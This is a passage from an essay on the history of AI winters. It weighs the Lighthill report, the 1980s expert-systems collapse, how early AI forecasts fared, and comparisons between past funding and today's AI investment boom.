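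It is a good explanation of how the story could have spread, but two pieces of evidence fit it badly. First, McCorduck noticed that MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 conference, and that other laboratories had sent fewer people than one would expect in a field of that size. If the newcomers were doing much of the research, they were not yet presenting much of it there. Second, Nilsson worked at SRI, lost DARPA's support for his own project and later wrote a long history of AI, so he should be the kind of witness Haigh has in mind. Yet Nilsson (2013), in *Boomtimes*, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 a boom. He grants that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but thinks the promise of applications kept up overall funding from both government and industry.

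This supports Haigh's main argument but weakens his explanation of the memory. It also suggests that the American 1970s are better described as a period when money for open-ended research became harder to get and money for applications became easier to get. For example, when ARPA stopped paying for SRI's robot, Peter Hart, another researcher there, turned to PROSPECTOR, a program that advised geologists on mineral deposits. In 1983 he helped found a company selling expert systems.

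Agar, unlike Haigh, accepts that Lighthill's report set off an AI winter. Much of the disagreement arises because their evidence covers different places. Agar's is mostly about Britain. Haigh has no membership figures for Britain, and SIGART, which belonged to an American society, could have tripled its membership while Edinburgh lost half its staff. Haigh shows that the British decline did not spread to the whole field, but his title claims more than that.

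### Comparison with the late 1980s

Haigh thinks the real AI winter followed the boom in expert systems. The most famous of these programs, XCON, chose the components for computers sold by the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Other companies rushed to copy the idea. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, a planned ten-year, $1 billion effort that included work on self-driving vehicles and an automated assistant for pilots.

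By the end of the decade much of this had failed. Companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then found they needed new specialists to keep the rules up to date. Digital itself had 59 technical staff doing this in 1989, and few other companies could afford as many. Cheaper general-purpose workstations ruined the makers of computers designed for AI programs. DARPA abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing funding towards high-performance numerical work.

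In Haigh's word counts, use of "artificial intelligence" rose sharply in the 1980s and fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 the phrase was less than a third as common as at its peak. "Expert systems" fell even faster. The counts show no comparable decline in "artificial intelligence" after the Lighthill report. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

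The financial evidence for the later winter is incomplete. In the National Research Council's figures, federal spending on AI, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, the last year covered. DARPA's spending on basic AI research had started to fall, from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but the figures stop too early to show how far the total fell afterwards. Haigh does not give SIGART's membership for the 1990s, so word frequency is the only one of his measures that covers both downturns. He also allows that teaching and research probably survived better than the decline in talk about AI suggests. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

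## What the episode teaches about forecasts, promises and funding

Some people see the Lighthill report as the work of a sober outsider who saw through a field's inflated promises, while others see a sceptic who wrote off a technology that went on to change the world. Which view is right depends partly on who forecast better, and most of the forecasts are specific enough to check.

### What the optimists expected

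In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the original less extravagant than its reputation. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, in face-to-face services and in some kinds of problem solving.

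Comparative advantage is only a weak defence of Simon's forecast. It determines which jobs it makes economic sense to give to machines, and people can have a comparative advantage even where machines do everything better. Simon made a technical claim about what machines would be able to do, and by 1980 it was plainly wrong. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him from the same year as that claim, when he expected someone to duplicate the brain's problem-solving powers "within the next decade".

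Twelve years later, some researchers' forecasts had hardly changed. Lighthill quoted letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists" who thought that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened by those dates.

A survey from 1972, the year of the letters, is the best evidence of how typical such views were. Michie published the results, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Lighthill's correspondents were therefore more optimistic than most of their colleagues, though not eccentric. No machine had reached that level by 2022, so only those who expected it to take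 more than 50 years can still be right.

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but he thinks later writers exaggerate how much hype there was. One notorious forecast may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

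Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the future chairman of ALPAC, that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted".

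### Scoring Lighthill

Lighthill's own forecasts were a mixture of good and bad:

| Lighthill's forecast | Outcome by 2000 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No highly general system that learns and can handle a large body of knowledge in the 20th century | Right | Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and perform many kinds of task |
| Machine reading of handwriting "completely out of reach" | Wrong: postal services and banks had machines that read handwritten addresses and cheques | Wrong: ordinary phones can do it |
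| Poor prospects for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable | Mostly wrong: companies sold them, though the output was often rough | Wrong: machine translation is an everyday product |
| AI splits into separate fields, each tied to its application | Largely right | Partly reversed: the name "AI" is back, and one model often serves many applications |

The last forecast was that AI would break up and its pieces would join control engineering, psychology and neurobiology. What happened partly fits. In a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh notes that until recently people were more likely to call the revival of neural networks "machine learning" than AI. But machine learning became a general field of its own, and its methods spread into vision, speech and translation.

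Some of these scores are debatable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge. Lighthill's remark about handwriting described the state of the art and gave no date, so a generous reader could leave it out. He also presented the first forecast as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, though he clearly agreed with them.

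Lighthill was right, and his correspondents were wrong, about the largest question, which was whether general machine intelligence would arrive before 2000. He was too pessimistic about single tasks. Minsky was closer to the truth about handwriting when he said in 1961 that he would bet on a computer eventually reading it faster than a person. More recent experts have also erred in both directions. Levermore (2023) compared forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016 with what followed, and judged that progress had been faster than they expected in text generation and coding but slower in game playing and robotics.

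Lighthill's forecasts stopped at 2000, so today's systems do not refute them. He considered speculation beyond that date too uncertain to mention, or to influence a decision about research. This was prudent forecasting, but a research council that followed it would have given no weight to benefits more than 28 years away, which turned out to include most of the value of machine learning research.

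### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, which chess illustrates. If a player has 35 possible moves in each position, a program that looks ahead *n* moves, counting each player's move separately, must consider 35ⁿ lines of play. That is about 1.5 million lines for four moves and 1.8 billion for six. A computer 1,000 times faster can examine 1,000 times as many lines, but this lets it look only about 1.9 moves further ahead (log 1,000 ÷ log 35), or roughly one more move by each player.

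Lighthill thought any general system with a large store of knowledge would fail for the same reason, since the number of ways to combine its facts grows much faster than the number of facts. Programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the task. In chess, for example, human experts devised the formula that scored each position, and the machine contributed speed. He therefore saw the success of these programs as a setback for AI's larger ambitions.

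McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it, whereas Lighthill used the word to mean stored human knowledge. Experiments with chess had also shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered more than the formula for scoring positions. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general methods for proving theorems, and he wished that inventors of general schemes would express their hopes more cautiously.

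Alpha-beta pruning, which programmers already used, illustrates his point. It skips any line that cannot change the choice of move. If the program examines the best moves first, the number of lines falls to roughly its square root, as though each position had about six moves instead of 35. The faster computer can then search nearly four moves further instead of two. The number of lines still grows exponentially with depth, so McCarthy had shown that researchers could slow the growth, but not that they could eliminate it.

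Neither Lighthill nor McCarthy foresaw how computer chess would develop. McCarthy bet £250 that programs would do much better by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program that year. He also thought that master-level play would probably require programs to recognise general patterns, or "chess ideas". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly through enormous speed and a scoring formula that people had worked on for years. Deep Blue was close to the kind of chess program Lighthill had described, but it played far better than he had led anyone to expect.

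The larger change came from learning. In 2017 the London company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing itself which moves to consider and how to judge a position. It beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described in 1972 is still real, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge needed to avoid it, one subject at a time.

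### A forecast addressed to the funder

Lighthill predicted that category B, the robots and general programs, would lose its funding. He made this prediction in a report to the Science Research Council, which supplied much of that funding in Britain, so the report could help make the prediction come true. He knew this, and wrote that the Council's decisions could have "a very substantial influence" on the British part of the field's future.

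The British outcome is poor evidence that Lighthill forecast well, because officials who cut a project they expect to fail also remove the chance of finding out that they were wrong. The Edinburgh robot Freddy might have led nowhere, but closing the project does not prove that it would have. The American experience is a fairer test, since the SRC had no power there. Money moved from open-ended research towards applications in the 1970s, and researchers dropped the AI name in the 1990s. These changes, which Lighthill could not have caused, give some support to his forecast of a split.

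Optimistic forecasts can affect funding too. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an over-optimistic timetable as a financing tool that brings in money before the technology is ready. Some of that money then pays for the research that makes the forecast come true, usually later than predicted.

### Does overpromising cause winters?

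The usual lesson of the episode is that researchers who promise too much suffer a backlash. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, treats the Lighthill report as marking a first AI winter, but he draws his lessons mainly from the later collapse of expert systems. His first lesson is that researchers should be careful about their claims.

The AI boom of the 1980s ended far worse than the one before it, although its promises were less bold. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and he thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. According to Huxiu, attendance at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that disappointing products, such as expert systems, do more damage than failed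 forecasts.

Broken promises are also too common to explain AI winters, which are rare. Huxiu collected 239 public promises and predictions about AI that named a target year, the earliest from 1958. Thirteen came true on time, about a tenth of those Huxiu could score. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, and 95 concerned self-driving cars, so the collection is hardly a fair sample of the field. Still, global private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013. When investors left particular areas, such as computer vision or business automation, they usually moved to another part of AI.

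Scarce funding may also have led researchers to exaggerate. In a 1982 magazine interview quoted by Muehlhauser, Patrick Winston of MIT said that AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce. Haigh's explanation is that early AI was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and had little to sell, so it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. On this view, dependence on a few sponsors led researchers to make the promises and also left the field vulnerable when a sponsor lost faith.

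Haigh's explanation fits the British case best, because one council's change of mind could do so much harm there. But having more sponsors does not fully protect a field. In the 1980s, corporate customers, private investors and several governments supported AI, and many of them lost interest within a few years of one another.

### Failure so far

A method that fails today may still work later. The roboticist Brooks (2026) writes in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* that "Things don't work until they do", and also that "Things work until they don't." Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than fifty years before a better design let them power factories. By about 1900 steam had stopped driving new inventions, though power stations still depend on it. Brooks thinks that neural networks, after some eighty years of machine learning research, could reach a similar limit,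 and that nobody knows when.

His rule is a good corrective to both Lighthill and Simon, but it doesn't help a funder decide which failing project to keep. The funder also has to ask what has failed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report that Muehlhauser, to his own surprise, found largely correct about the methods of the time. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. Much of Lighthill's pessimism needs the same qualification. He had good evidence that hand-written general programs were failing, but much less about what machines could learn with more data and computing power.

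### The episode in current arguments

The Lighthill report now appears most often in arguments about whether AI is in a bubble. Bushell, for example, described the current choice as "a true technological leap or a financial bubble" and cited the report as proof that the concern is old. The comparison is loose because Lighthill was advising on research grants, and nobody could lose savings on a research project like the Freddy robot. A technology can also be both a leap and a bubble, as the internet was around 2000.

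*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) is closer to Lighthill's subject. Bender, a linguist, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It began as a marketing term in a 1955 grant proposal and now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and text generators. In her view, putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly.

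Lighthill would have recognised Bender's argument that AI is not one thing, and it is still a strong criticism of the label. It describes the machines less well, because one language model now translates, answers questions and writes computer code, while in 2000 translation and question answering were the work of separate programs. Bender also repeats the standard account of the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, in which AI went through a winter, but it is unclear what that means if AI is not one thing.

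Haigh avoids this problem by treating AI as a brand, which can have booms and busts even if the research behind it does not. On the web page of his *AI History Project*, he finds very little continuity since the 1950s in the technologies called AI or in their funding sources, but a constant rhetoric of imminent revolution.

There have been too few AI winters to establish a cycle. Senator counts two, while Haigh and Huxiu accept only the one that began in the late 1980s, and even two would be too few to show how often winters come or what causes them. The better studies of investment booms use many more cases. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers some 200 booms in technologies that needed a large physical build-out, such as nuclear power. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.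 *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) puts the probability of a current AI bubble at 97%, based on 170 years of financial journalism. These figures concern investors' losses and are weak evidence of whether the technology works.

### Funding then and now

Far more money goes into AI now than in the 1970s and 1980s. ARPA's four programmes closest to AI cost $14.3 million in fiscal 1972. Senator cites estimates that investment in expert systems was about $1 billion a year in 1985. Huxiu, using Stanford University's AI Index, puts global private investment in AI at $344.7 billion in 2025. These figures measure different things and are not adjusted for inflation, but no adjustment would close the gap.

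The source of the money matters more for the comparison. In 1973 a few officials could end a line of research by not renewing a grant. AI companies now have paying customers, and Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. They think this separates AI from past busts, in which companies built ahead of demand. But revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years.

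The rest comes from stock markets, large technology companies and lenders. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, and Huxiu estimates AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion. No committee could cut off all of this money, but debt brings a risk that the laboratories of the 1970s did not face. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre must pay its lenders even if customers are slow to arrive, whereas Edinburgh never had to repay its grants. Investors can also change their minds faster than a research council. Huxiu reports that the chip maker Nvidia recently lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks.

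A crash would not necessarily stop technical progress. Edinburgh developed its version of Prolog during the supposed first winter, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the decade after the expert systems bust. More recently, investment in self-driving cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Huxiu's data, adjusted for inflation. Many companies closed or sold themselves in between, but the survivors kept working, and one of them, Waymo, received 68% of the money invested since 2024.

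Progress at the frontier of AI may be more vulnerable to funding cuts now than it was during the first AI winter. David Warren could write a programming language in a small department with modest equipment, but the largest current models need data centres that only a few companies can afford. A long fall in investment would probably slow work on such models, even if cheaper research continued.
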